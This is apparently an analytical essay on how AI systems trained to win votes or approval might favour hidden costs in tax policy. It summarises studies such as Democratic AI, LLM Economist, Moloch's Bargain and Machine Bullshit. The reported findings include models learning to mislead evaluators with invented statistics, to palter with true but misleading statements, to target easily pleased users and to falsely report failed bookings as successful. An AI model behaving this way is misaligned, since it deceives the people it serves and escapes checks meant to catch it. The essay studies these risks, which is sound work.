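The cost of preventing damage comes before the benefit, which people may not notice at all. A homeowner whose street doesn't flood can't easily tell whether a new drainage channel saved her house or the storm was mild.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed each county over time and controlled for national swings and the county's past votes. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, gained no detectable votes. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief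 and $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness seems to have been a much better investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms was followed by about 0.105% less damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so about $6.7 million in extra spending saved about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent, within a single term. Healy and Malhotra then assumed that the protection wears out by 6% a year and that money earns 4% interest. On those assumptions, each term's saving is worth about a third less than the one before, and the savings together are worth about $15 per dollar spent.

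The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about $1.60 to $13 saved in a single term. It is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar might go to a less urgent project.

Impatience doesn't explain the results well, despite the word "myopic" in the title. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They also rewarded relief spending from the whole three years before an election about as much as relief in the final year. Who received the money mattered more. Voters didn't reward relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, but they did reward relief paid directly to individuals, such as a cheque for a ruined crop, where the recipient knows exactly what the government did for her.

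Other research suggests that people would support preparedness if they knew more about it. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study that traced opposition to missing or mistaken information about the advantages of preparedness, rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study, reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, but legislators remain more willing to pay for relief.

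These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people can approve of flood defences when asked about them and still not notice them when choosing a president. A person comparing two written proposals sees the flood defences on the page, with their expected savings if the model includes them. A system trained on such comparisons might therefore propose more preparedness than elected politicians do, while one trained on how satisfied people feel a year later would probably propose too little, as politicians do.

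### What an approval-maximizing designer would propose

The evidence on taxes and benefits suggests that someone designing a policy only to win approval would give the benefit to identifiable people as a single conspicuous payment, soon enough to affect their votes. The designer would include the cost in a price, spread it over small instalments or defer it until after the vote. If people might overlook the benefit, the designer would spend some of the money on making them notice it.

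Three invented measures show how these choices affect a household. The first improves flood defences, and the household notices only 40% of the benefit. The second sends the household £100 of borrowed money, and the household notices only half of the eventual cost. The third repeats the first but diverts £20 of the benefit into letters, signs and ceremonies that make the household notice all the rest.

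| | Flood defences | Cheque on credit | Publicized flood defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | £100 | £100 | £80 |
| Benefit that the household notices | £40 | £100 | £80 |
| True cost | £50 | £120 | £50 |
| Cost that the household notices | £50 | £60 | £50 |
| Perceived value | −£10 | +£40 | +£30 |
| True value | +£50 | −£20 | +£30 |

The true cost of the loan is the value today of its repayments. People have good reason to count a later payment as less than an immediate one. At 4% interest, for example, a bill for £178 due in ten years is equivalent to £120 today, and voters are under an illusion if they treat it as £60.

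The cheque on credit is deceptive inflation compared with the plain flood defences. The household overestimates the cheque's value by £60 but doesn't overestimate the flood defences at all, so the cheque looks better. Publicizing the flood defences is overjustification, because it stops the household underestimating them but costs it £20 of real value. Making a benefit easier to see isn't overjustification if it costs nothing, as with Vora's redesigned carbon tax.

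Real cases are harder to classify. Pension promises are deceptive inflation if taxpayers underestimate the bill, but not in Glaeser and Ponzetto's model, where uninformed voters are right on average. Paying Canada's rebate quarterly would be overjustification only if the extra administration cost more than the convenience was worth. Voters might judge a disaster relief cheque itself correctly, since the loss comes from the preparedness that the government did not fund.

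That loss is the opposite of the danger from hidden taxes, and the plain flood defences show how training could produce it. They are worth more to the household than either alternative, but they look worse than doing nothing. If a model starts by proposing the three measures equally often, with β at 0.05 and a training pressure of k = 2, Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that training would lead it to propose the cheque on credit 73% of the time, the publicized flood defences 27% and the plain ones less than 1%.

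Developers might find it harder to detect that a model has stopped proposing flood defences or a carbon rebate than to detect a hidden tax. People eventually pay a hidden tax, so somebody may complain, and developers who collect feedback after the consequences appear can record the complaint. When the model leaves out a policy, voters can't judge it or report its consequences.

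## AI systems trained to win votes for redistribution rules

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an AI system directly on people's votes, with winning them as its only goal. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of people play an investment game under two rules for dividing the proceeds, one of them designed by the AI, then vote for the rule they wanted to play under again. The experiment was a small version of the vote on the clinics, except that the players could see almost everything the rule did to them.

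### The investment game

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same number, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Each player keeps some coins and puts the rest into a common fund, which grows by 60% before the rule divides it among the four. The group earns most if everybody contributes everything, but whether a player gains by contributing depends on the rule.

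Koster and colleagues compared the AI system's rule with three standard ones. The "strict egalitarian" rule divides the fund equally. The "libertarian" rule pays each player 1.6 times what she put in. The "liberal egalitarian" rule divides the fund according to the fraction of her coins each player contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 5 out of 10. The table shows how many coins players would have after one round if the rich player started with 10 coins and the others each started with 4 and contributed them all.

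| Rule | Rich player, if she contributes everything | Each other player | Rich player, if she contributes nothing | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 8.8 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 6.4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10 | 6.4 |

Either egalitarian rule is best for the three poorer players only if the rich player contributes, but under both rules she earns more by contributing nothing. To win the poorer players' votes, a rule must therefore share out some of her money without making her stop contributing.

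### Training on simulated players

Training the system on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers simulated them. They used about 4,800 recorded games to train neural networks that predicted how many coins a person would contribute next. For votes, they used a fixed formula. Pilot studies had shown that the best predictor of a person's vote was her relative payout, meaning what she received from the fund divided by the coins she started with. The simulated players voted for rule A over rule B with probability

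σ(1.4 × (relative payout under A − relative payout under B)),

where σ is the same function as in Lang and colleagues' model and the relative payouts are totals over ten rounds. One extra coin over the whole game raises the chance of winning a player's vote from 50% to 59% if she gets 4 coins a round, but only to 53% if she gets 10. Votes from poorer players are therefore cheaper to win.

Another network designed the rule. In each round, it took in everyone's starting coins and contributions and produced four shares adding up to 100%. At each training step, the computer simulated 512 games under this rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament of simulated elections. It then adjusted the network to win more of the resulting 2,048 votes. After 10,000 steps, the network had practised on more than five million games. The researchers then tested the rule on new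 people. They could use those people's games to improve the simulated players and then repeat the process.

The voting formula counts the coins a player receives from the fund but not the coins she puts in. Suppose one rule leads the rich player to contribute all 10 of her coins and pays her 8.8, while under another rule she contributes nothing and keeps her 10. Under the formula, she will almost certainly vote for the first rule, although it leaves her 1.2 coins poorer each round. In effect, the simulated voters give their own contributions an attention weight of zero, and training rewards the system for drawing coins into the fund even when the contributor loses coins as a result.

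This probably did little harm, because contributions make the group richer and players with higher payouts usually end up with more coins. Real players may not vote this way either. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best predictor of people's votes in a later questionnaire was which rule they thought would make them individually better off. The researchers have published their data, so somebody could check whether final earnings predict votes better than payouts do.

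### How people voted

The system's rule beat every rival overall.

| Rival | Votes for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The figure for human referees comes from the published paper, and the preprint gives 63.3%.

The winning rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. Koster and colleagues conclude that people like rules that punish free riders.

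The system's rule was less successful in unequal groups. Where the poorer players received 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, close enough to half that the two rules may have been equally popular. The simulated voters did not predict these differences well. In the most unequal groups, they gave the system's rule 51.3% of their votes against the same rival, while real people gave it 43.5%. In groups where everyone started with 10 coins, the simulated voters gave it 51.9% and real people gave it 64.5%.

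The human referees were 61 former players who earned £2 for each vote they won. They tied payouts less closely to contributions than the network did, and gave too little to poorer players who contributed generously. They had practised on only three full games, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people could learn to design an equally popular rule.

We learn more about approval training from the contest with the rule trained on rational players. These simulated players knew the redistribution rule exactly and adjusted their contributions to earn more. When starting coins were unequal, the rule trained on them paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, including the poorer players. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally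 popular.

Training on imitated people therefore produced a different rule from training on rational players, and it was more popular because it suited how people really behave. The imitated and rational players voted by the same formula, so this is evidence about how people contribute, not how they vote. The system adapted to how people respond to a tax when they earn or spend money, but the experiment did not test whether it would also adapt to mistakes people make when they vote.

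The rich player's ability to stop contributing also protected her from the other three, who could outvote her. She could see how much the rule took from her, and everyone lost when she withheld her coins. If she hadn't noticed how much she was losing, she might have kept contributing, much as drivers who paid by transponder reacted less to toll increases. A vote-winning rule could therefore have taken more from her if the levy had been less visible.

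### What the players could see

After each round, a screen showed what each player had contributed and would have received if the fund had been divided equally. A chart beside this showed, to one decimal place, what each player received after the "referee" had redistributed the money. A player whose bar fell from 8.8 to 5 could see that the referee had cost her 3.8 coins. A final panel showed everybody's total earnings for the round.

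The system had few ways to hide a cost. It could only divide the fund, so it couldn't create or destroy coins, borrow from a later round, or describe its rule in flattering terms. Players also experienced each rule for ten rounds before voting, and they knew a vote was coming. They therefore had the kind of experience before their first vote that the Innsbruck students gained only afterwards. The experiment shows that approval training can find a popular rule when voters are well informed, but it can't show what the same training would do if the system had costs to hide.

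The players did not know the rule, however, because the researchers never explained it. A player who contributed 40% of her coins and got almost nothing back might not guess that contributing half would have paid much better. She also could not easily tell how much the rule affected other people's contributions. Koster and colleagues say that people might have responded differently to a verbal description of each rule, which is usually all voters have when they first judge a new tax.

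After the vote, the researchers asked which of the two referees was "more transparent or predictable". People chose the system's rule over both the one trained on rational players and the strict egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues call the second result "perhaps incongruous", since dividing the fund equally is about as simple as a rule can be. Under that rule, the charts before and after redistribution looked the same.

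People's answers to nearly all of the questions, including the one about transparency, were related to how they had just voted. Some may have called a rule transparent because they liked it. A developer who checked for hidden taxes by asking voters whether a proposal seemed transparent might be misled for the same reason.

The system's rule was fairly simple. The researchers designed the network without memory, so a player's payout depended only on the current round. They could draw the whole rule as a map showing how the rich player's share changed with her contribution and the other players' contributions.

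### Training on votes again and again

Simulated players have a basic limitation, which *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes as a paradox. To train a good rule, researchers need to know how people would behave under it, but they can record that behavior only after they have the rule. People may also behave differently under a new rule than they did under old ones.

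Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, dealt with this by alternating between training and new experiments. They began with a random rule for the same investment game. Each group played two games under the same rule and voted for the game they preferred. The two games differed only by chance in how people played, but over many groups the votes showed what sort of payouts people liked. The researchers trained simulated players on the results, improved the rule and recruited new groups to play under it.

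Seven cycles with 1,656 people produced a rule much like the earlier one, using about a quarter as many recorded games. It won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The rule became harsher during training. For example, when the poorer players each contributed 2 of their 8 coins, a rich player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund after four cycles but 6.1% after seven.

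This system learned how people vote instead of using a fixed formula. Its voting model took in everybody's starting coins, contributions and payouts in each round, and weighted those numbers to best predict the votes. Tacchetti and colleagues say that the original Democratic AI networks imitated votes too, but the original paper's methods section describes only the fixed formula.

Learning a voting model from votes can make it more accurate, but can also make it pick up voters' mistakes. Suppose a version of the game charged players two kinds of fee, and players consistently noticed only half the amount of one. The model would predict votes better by giving that fee half the weight, and the next training cycle would then reward a rule that relied more on that fee.

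If players discovered the fee and began to vote against it, the model would learn to avoid it when the cycle was repeated, but training could instead shift the cost to some other fee that they overlooked. Balaguer and colleagues found that models trained in early cycles predicted later groups' behaviour less well, so people were changing how they played as the rule changed.

Trying this method on a real population would subject people to taxes that are still being developed. Balaguer and colleagues say their method, in its present form, suits only situations where such experiments are safe. They suggest that researchers could restrict the range of possible rules beforehand or start with simulated data.

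In their 2025 review of this research, Tacchetti and colleagues say that building systems that are both powerful and transparent is an unsolved problem. A network with memory could base a player's payout on what the player did several rounds ago. This might win more votes, but players would find it harder to work out what they were paying and why. Unlike the rulers in Puviani's theory, an AI system could produce complex taxes only because complexity helped it in other ways, but voters would still lose track of the cost.

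In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues raise other doubts about using votes as a training target. People who know that their votes will train a system might vote strategically to influence the eventual rule, and a simple majority can ignore a minority's legitimate interests. They also call training on votes a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leaders. They say that research on AI-designed policies is still mostly testing whether the idea can work.

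### Planners that pursue welfare

An AI system that designs taxes can be trained to maximize social welfare instead of votes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner trained this way in a simulated economy, where it set income tax rates and returned the revenue equally to everyone. The workers were AI agents that gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. They learned to maximize their own well-being, and they never voted. The planner's reward was either the product of equality and total income or a weighted average of the workers' well-being.

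Economists already have Emmanuel Saez's formula for the best income tax in a much simpler economy with only one step. In that economy, the planner's tax matched the formula's to within statistical noise, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In one version of the economy with houses, Zheng and colleagues found that the planner improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 12% compared with Saez's formula.

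A planner rewarded for true value would choose the direct tax in the earlier example, although the hidden tax wins more votes. But someone has to measure true value. Zheng and colleagues could calculate their workers' well-being exactly because they had written the formula for it, whereas a government has to argue about what well-being is and estimate it from incomplete data. The workers in their study also learned to respond to taxes rationally, so the planner had no inattention to exploit. If workers overlooked some taxes and kept working just as hard, even a planner rewarded for welfare instead of votes might prefer those taxes, because they would raise money without discouraging work.

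Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the AI Economist set tax rates above 50% at all income levels and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes, and they doubt that voters would accept them. Training a planner on votes would reward it for lowering those rates or, if it could, making them harder to see.

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave a similar job to a language model. It set tax rates over 120 simulated months for 50 households, which were also run by a language model. The researchers prompted it to build the society it considered best, and scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity. In the long run, its tax rates scored higher than American federal rates and a version of Saez's formula. The households chose how much to work and spend, but did not vote.

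Wang and colleagues' example of a household's prompt lists the tax rates but doesn't mention that the revenue is returned in equal payments. If researchers asked the household to vote using only this information, it would see the tax but not the payment it would get back. It might then reject a tax that made it better off, like the French respondents who expected to lose from the carbon rebate. Developers who train a system on simulated voters could therefore create a fiscal illusion by accident if they leave such information out of the voters' prompts.

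### Elections among simulated citizens

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models the roles of up to 100 American workers with different jobs, incomes and opinions. Another language model, the planner, proposed income tax rates to increase social welfare. In one version, the workers voted each year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. The elections selected planners without retraining the underlying model, so this is not approval training in the strict sense. The planners improved their proposals by reading records of earlier results in their prompts.

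In a run with three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than the other two. Fiscal illusion is an unlikely explanation, because the workers could see their tax rate, their income before and after tax, and the payment they got back. The majority could outvote the third worker. Better information would not necessarily change such a result, so a proposal can have the informed approval of most voters and still treat a minority badly.

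In a larger run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply under some planners and drifted under others. Karten and colleagues argue that this turnover can sometimes do better than a fixed tax schedule, because elections keep bringing in new ideas.

Unlike DeepMind's network, the candidates wrote their own platforms. In an example from Karten and colleagues, a candidate plans to cut rates for middle incomes and raise them by two percentage points on incomes above $1 million, reasoning that this would protect its own ability to reinvest "while sounding fair to the median voter". The tax rise is visible, so this isn't a low-visibility design, but the language model's reasoning covers how the proposal will sound as well as what it will do. One example can't show how common such reasoning was.

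In some runs, the planner's welfare goal also depended partly on approval. Each simulated worker judged whether the tax policy was satisfactory, and dissatisfaction could halve the worker's measured well-being. The planner could therefore increase measured welfare by choosing taxes that workers said they were happy with. One simulated worker, a civil engineer, accepts taxes as long as the government "visibly" spends the money on roads, schools and hospitals. The planner could set only tax rates, but if it had also controlled spending, it might have gained by choosing conspicuous projects over more useful ones. A developer who replaces votes with a welfare measure may bring back the same incentive if the measure depends on how people feel about their taxes.

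### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tests whether a system trained on votes would choose taxes that voters tend to overlook. The players in Democratic AI were real voters, but the system could not make its redistribution harder to see. The AI Economist and TaxAgent had no voters. The simulated citizens in LLM Economist voted, but only on planners who set income tax rates.

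*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) uses TaxAI, a simulation that has another part of what such a test would need. Its simulated government learns to set income, wealth and consumption taxes together, so it could shift revenue from income tax to consumption tax, which people in the real world might notice less. But the simulated government doesn't need households' votes, so it has no electoral reason to make that shift.

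A limited search of research papers from October 2025 onwards found no experiment that trained an AI designer on votes while letting it vary how visible taxes were, though the search may have missed one. Without such an experiment, the argument that these systems would drift towards hidden taxes still depends on combining evidence about voters with evidence about AI systems.

A direct test could use a game similar to the one in Balaguer and colleagues' study, with a charge that the system could show in the players' charts or leave out. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since they spent about $40,000 on their study.

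## Language models trained to please voters and evaluators

The network in Democratic AI could win votes only by changing who received the coins. A language model that writes the leaflet for a tax can also win votes by changing what people read, even if the tax stays the same. Researchers have trained several language models to write text that people, or simulated people, approve of. Their experiments test how such training affects claims the audience can't check, though they weren't designed to study taxes.

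### Campaign speeches for simulated voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write campaign speeches. Each model received the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote one paragraph, with instructions to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 voters from short character sketches, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The voters chose between two speeches. They saw only the speeches, so they couldn't check them against the biography.

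El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the speech that most of the voters preferred and trained the model to imitate it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each voter had written about the speeches. They compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new candidates and had GPT-4o check the speeches for "disinformation" and populist language.

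| Model and method | Votes won against the original model | Speeches with "disinformation" | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.41% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.04% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.16% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.87% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |

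The abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. Llama, trained with text feedback, gained 4.87 points, while its disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populist rhetoric by 8.5%. The 22.3% and 12.5% increases came from Qwen, trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.41 points.

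Percentages like these also make a small change sound large. For Llama, the rise in disinformation is about 14 more speeches out of 1,024. If the speeches are independent, the sampling error on each difference is about one percentage point. No single comparison is therefore conclusive, although all four differences are in the same direction.

"Disinformation" here means only numbers or statistics that did not appear in the biography, and GPT-4o would have flagged even correct ones. Added numbers can't explain much of the extra support. Even if adding a number took a speech from no votes to every vote, the net rise in speeches with added numbers would account for only 1.3 points of Llama's 4.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps tone. In one example, the original model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions had him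 opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

When El and Zou replaced the character sketches with each voter's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models won even more votes, between 54% and 57%. But disinformation did not rise on average, falling by 12% for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning and rising by 2 to 8% in the other three cases. Populist language rose by 19% on average. The way a developer describes simulated voters therefore affects what a model learns from them, even when the same language model plays them all.

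El and Zou tested only the sales pitch task on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama's pitches 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% rate among simulated customers. This is good evidence that simulated approval can predict real approval of an advertisement. Only simulated voters judged the campaign speeches. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected an attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, so the results cover only the two small models.

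### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Simulated voters might be easier to fool than people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators in an earlier experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so few people could have read a whole one in that time. In a second task, programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The evaluators earned more when they were right.

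Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built for this task and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
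| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly increased how often the models' answers and programs were correct. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

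The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently, and supported them with selected quotations or invented statistics that people found convincing. In the programming task, the training reward depended on whether each program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on simple tests. The trained model's faulty programs often passed the evaluators' own tests. A tax can pass a simple test in a similar way, since a voter who checks her payslip to see whether a measure costs her anything will not see a charge on wholesalers.

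Newer work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model had trained on passages cut to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. They estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. When the researchers reran the original training, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it could improve only by making its answers more convincing.

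Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full passage mattered. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, rerun the programming experiment or test the specific reward model.

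A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that withholding the passage from the specific reward model was realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long text either, and that many developers have to shorten what their models read. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices, and that a developer would normally regard them as bugs.

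Voters often judge a leaflet without seeing who will bear the cost of a tax, like the reward model without the passage. But a capable model that drafts a tax can work out who bears it, unlike the model with the shortened passage. The corrected experiment suggests that such a model will learn to tell the truth if the truth wins more approval. The wholesalers' charge is a harder case, because an accurate account of its cost would probably win less approval.

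### True statements that mislead

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what a model leaves out, which neither experiment above did. It used a simulated shop where the customer could see only each product's price and had to ask an assistant about its features. The assistant's information sometimes showed that a product had a feature, sometimes showed that it didn't, and sometimes left this unknown. The researchers compared Llama models before and after training for the user's immediate satisfaction.

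Llama-3-8B stated falsehoods far more often after training. It claimed that a missing feature was present 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the available information didn't show whether the feature was present, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's estimates of what was true, measured by the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, hardly got worse, but its claims followed those estimates less closely.

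Liang and colleagues also looked for paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. Their example is an adviser who mentions that a fund has produced strong returns but leaves out its high risk. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop and became more harmful. The researchers scored how well each customer's purchase turned out and estimated the separate effect of four kinds of misleading language. Paltering lowered the score by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. Claims without evidence lowered it by between 0.5 and 0.6 both times, so after training they were associated with less harm than paltering.

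The shop is an extreme case, because a customer who can't check anything rewards the assistant for an encouraging answer. On a set of political questions, the same training raised paltering by only 4.1%. The measurements are also uncertain, because a language model classified the answers as misleading or not, and people who judged the same kind of material agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

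Most tests of deceptive language models wouldn't detect this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, reviewed 50 such tests and found that all look for invented facts, nine look for omissions and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Omissions are hard to test for because somebody has to specify what the model should have included. That may be easier for a tax than for most subjects, since a voter nearly always needs to know how much the tax costs and who bears it.

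### Two leaflets for the same clinics

A model could describe the clinics and the charge on wholesalers in either of these ways:

> **Leaflet A.** Every town will get a new clinic. A charge on wholesalers will pay for the clinics. Shop prices will rise as a result, and an average household will pay about £300 more a year.

> **Leaflet B.** Every town will get a new clinic. A charge on wholesalers will pay for it. Nobody's income tax will go up.

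Every sentence in both leaflets is true, but leaflet B leaves out who bears the charge, and its last sentence encourages readers to conclude that they won't bear it. Suppose the clinics are worth £250 a year to a household, readers of leaflet A count the whole £300, and readers of leaflet B guess that they will bear about half of it. The choice rule from Lang and colleagues' model, with β at 0.01, would then give the following votes.

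| | Leaflet A | Leaflet B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | £250 | £250 |
| True cost | £300 | £300 |
| Cost that readers expect | £300 | £150 |
| Perceived value | −£50 | +£100 |
| True value | −£50 | −£50 |
| Share voting for the clinics | 38% | 73% |

The 35-point gap is invented, but it is not far from the drop of nearly 30 points that Dolan reported when a survey question mentioned the cost. Leaflet B's reward is 1.5 higher. If a model initially wrote leaflets like B 20% of the time, Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that it would write them 53% of the time at a training pressure of k = 1 and 83% at k = 2.

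This depends on how the developer collects the votes. A reader who sees both leaflets and knows that they describe the same measure learns the cost from leaflet A, and might mark leaflet B down for leaving it out. A reader who gives a thumbs-up to a single leaflet can't make that comparison. In El and Zou's experiment, the simulated voters saw two speeches describing the same person but were told that two candidates were running. A voter who took leaflets A and B for separate proposals would likewise think that only the one in leaflet A cost her £300.

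El and Zou's test for disinformation would pass leaflet B, since it contains no numbers, but might flag leaflet A. If the model's instructions gave the total revenue and the number of households, and the model divided the revenue by the number of households to get £300, that figure would count as a number that was not in the instructions. A developer who penalized added numbers during training could therefore discourage the model from working out what a tax costs each household.

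A model can also win votes from people who make no mistakes in reasoning by choosing what to disclose. Suppose 30 of every 100 tax proposals are good for a voter's household, and she votes yes only when she thinks the chance that a proposal is good is at least one half. She votes for none of them if she learns nothing about each proposal, and for the 30 good ones if she learns everything. Now suppose the proposer designs and publishes a cost test that all 30 good proposals pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. A proposal that passes has an even chance of being good, so she votes for all 60 that pass, even if she knows exactly how the test works.

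Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. It makes Lang and colleagues' result about evaluators who correctly allow for what they can't see less reassuring. The voter's estimates are right on average here too, but she can only vote yes or no, and the proposer gains by making bad proposals look just good enough for her to accept.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built training environments around this theory. One language model chose what to reveal about a debatable claim, and earned a reward when a second model moved towards accepting it. After training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger models. Forty-five people reviewed 149 conversations from a similar set-up, and their judgements suggested that the listening model's changes in position were reasonable. The result makes it plausible that a small model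 could learn which facts about a tax to put in a leaflet, although the listener in training was another model rather than a person.

### Learning which users are easy to please

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can describe the same tax differently to each person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist for support with harmful plans, such as taking drugs. Most users rated the chatbot well for good advice, but a few rated it well for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else responsibly.

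In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences. On political questions, it learned to agree with users' opinions, however extreme. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong with the trained models and detected no change in the version that misbehaved with only 2% of users.

Attempts to correct the training had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, but this had little effect on the harmful advice. They also used another model to remove bad conversations from the data. When they did this for a chatbot that had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, it stopped making the false claims but began talking users out of booking. Similarly, a model trained on data filtered to remove false statements about a tax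 might still change the subject.

For the clinics, the model might give leaflet A's account to people who ask about prices and leaflet B's to people who don't. In Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's shopping experiment, 38% of participants behaved as if the sales tax did not exist, so the group worth targeting could be much larger than 2%. A model has less opportunity to tailor its answers to anonymous evaluators. Williams and colleagues point out that it usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can exploit only mistakes that many of them share.

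The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad behaviour. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this study, say that training on user feedback has already made commercial systems mislead people, although they consider ratings by paid annotators an importantly different case. The political evidence also suggests that knowing who someone is helps less in persuading them than one might expect.

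### Persuasion and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after the conversation, on a 0-to-100 scale. Giving the model information about the participant's views or background added only about 0.4 points to its effect.

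Training for persuasion had a larger effect. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had the persuading model write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points for two Llama models, and raised the effect of the smaller one from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively, possibly because the replies they wrote at each turn were too similar to offer much choice.

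The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Models given this instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given this instruction and fewer than 10 otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

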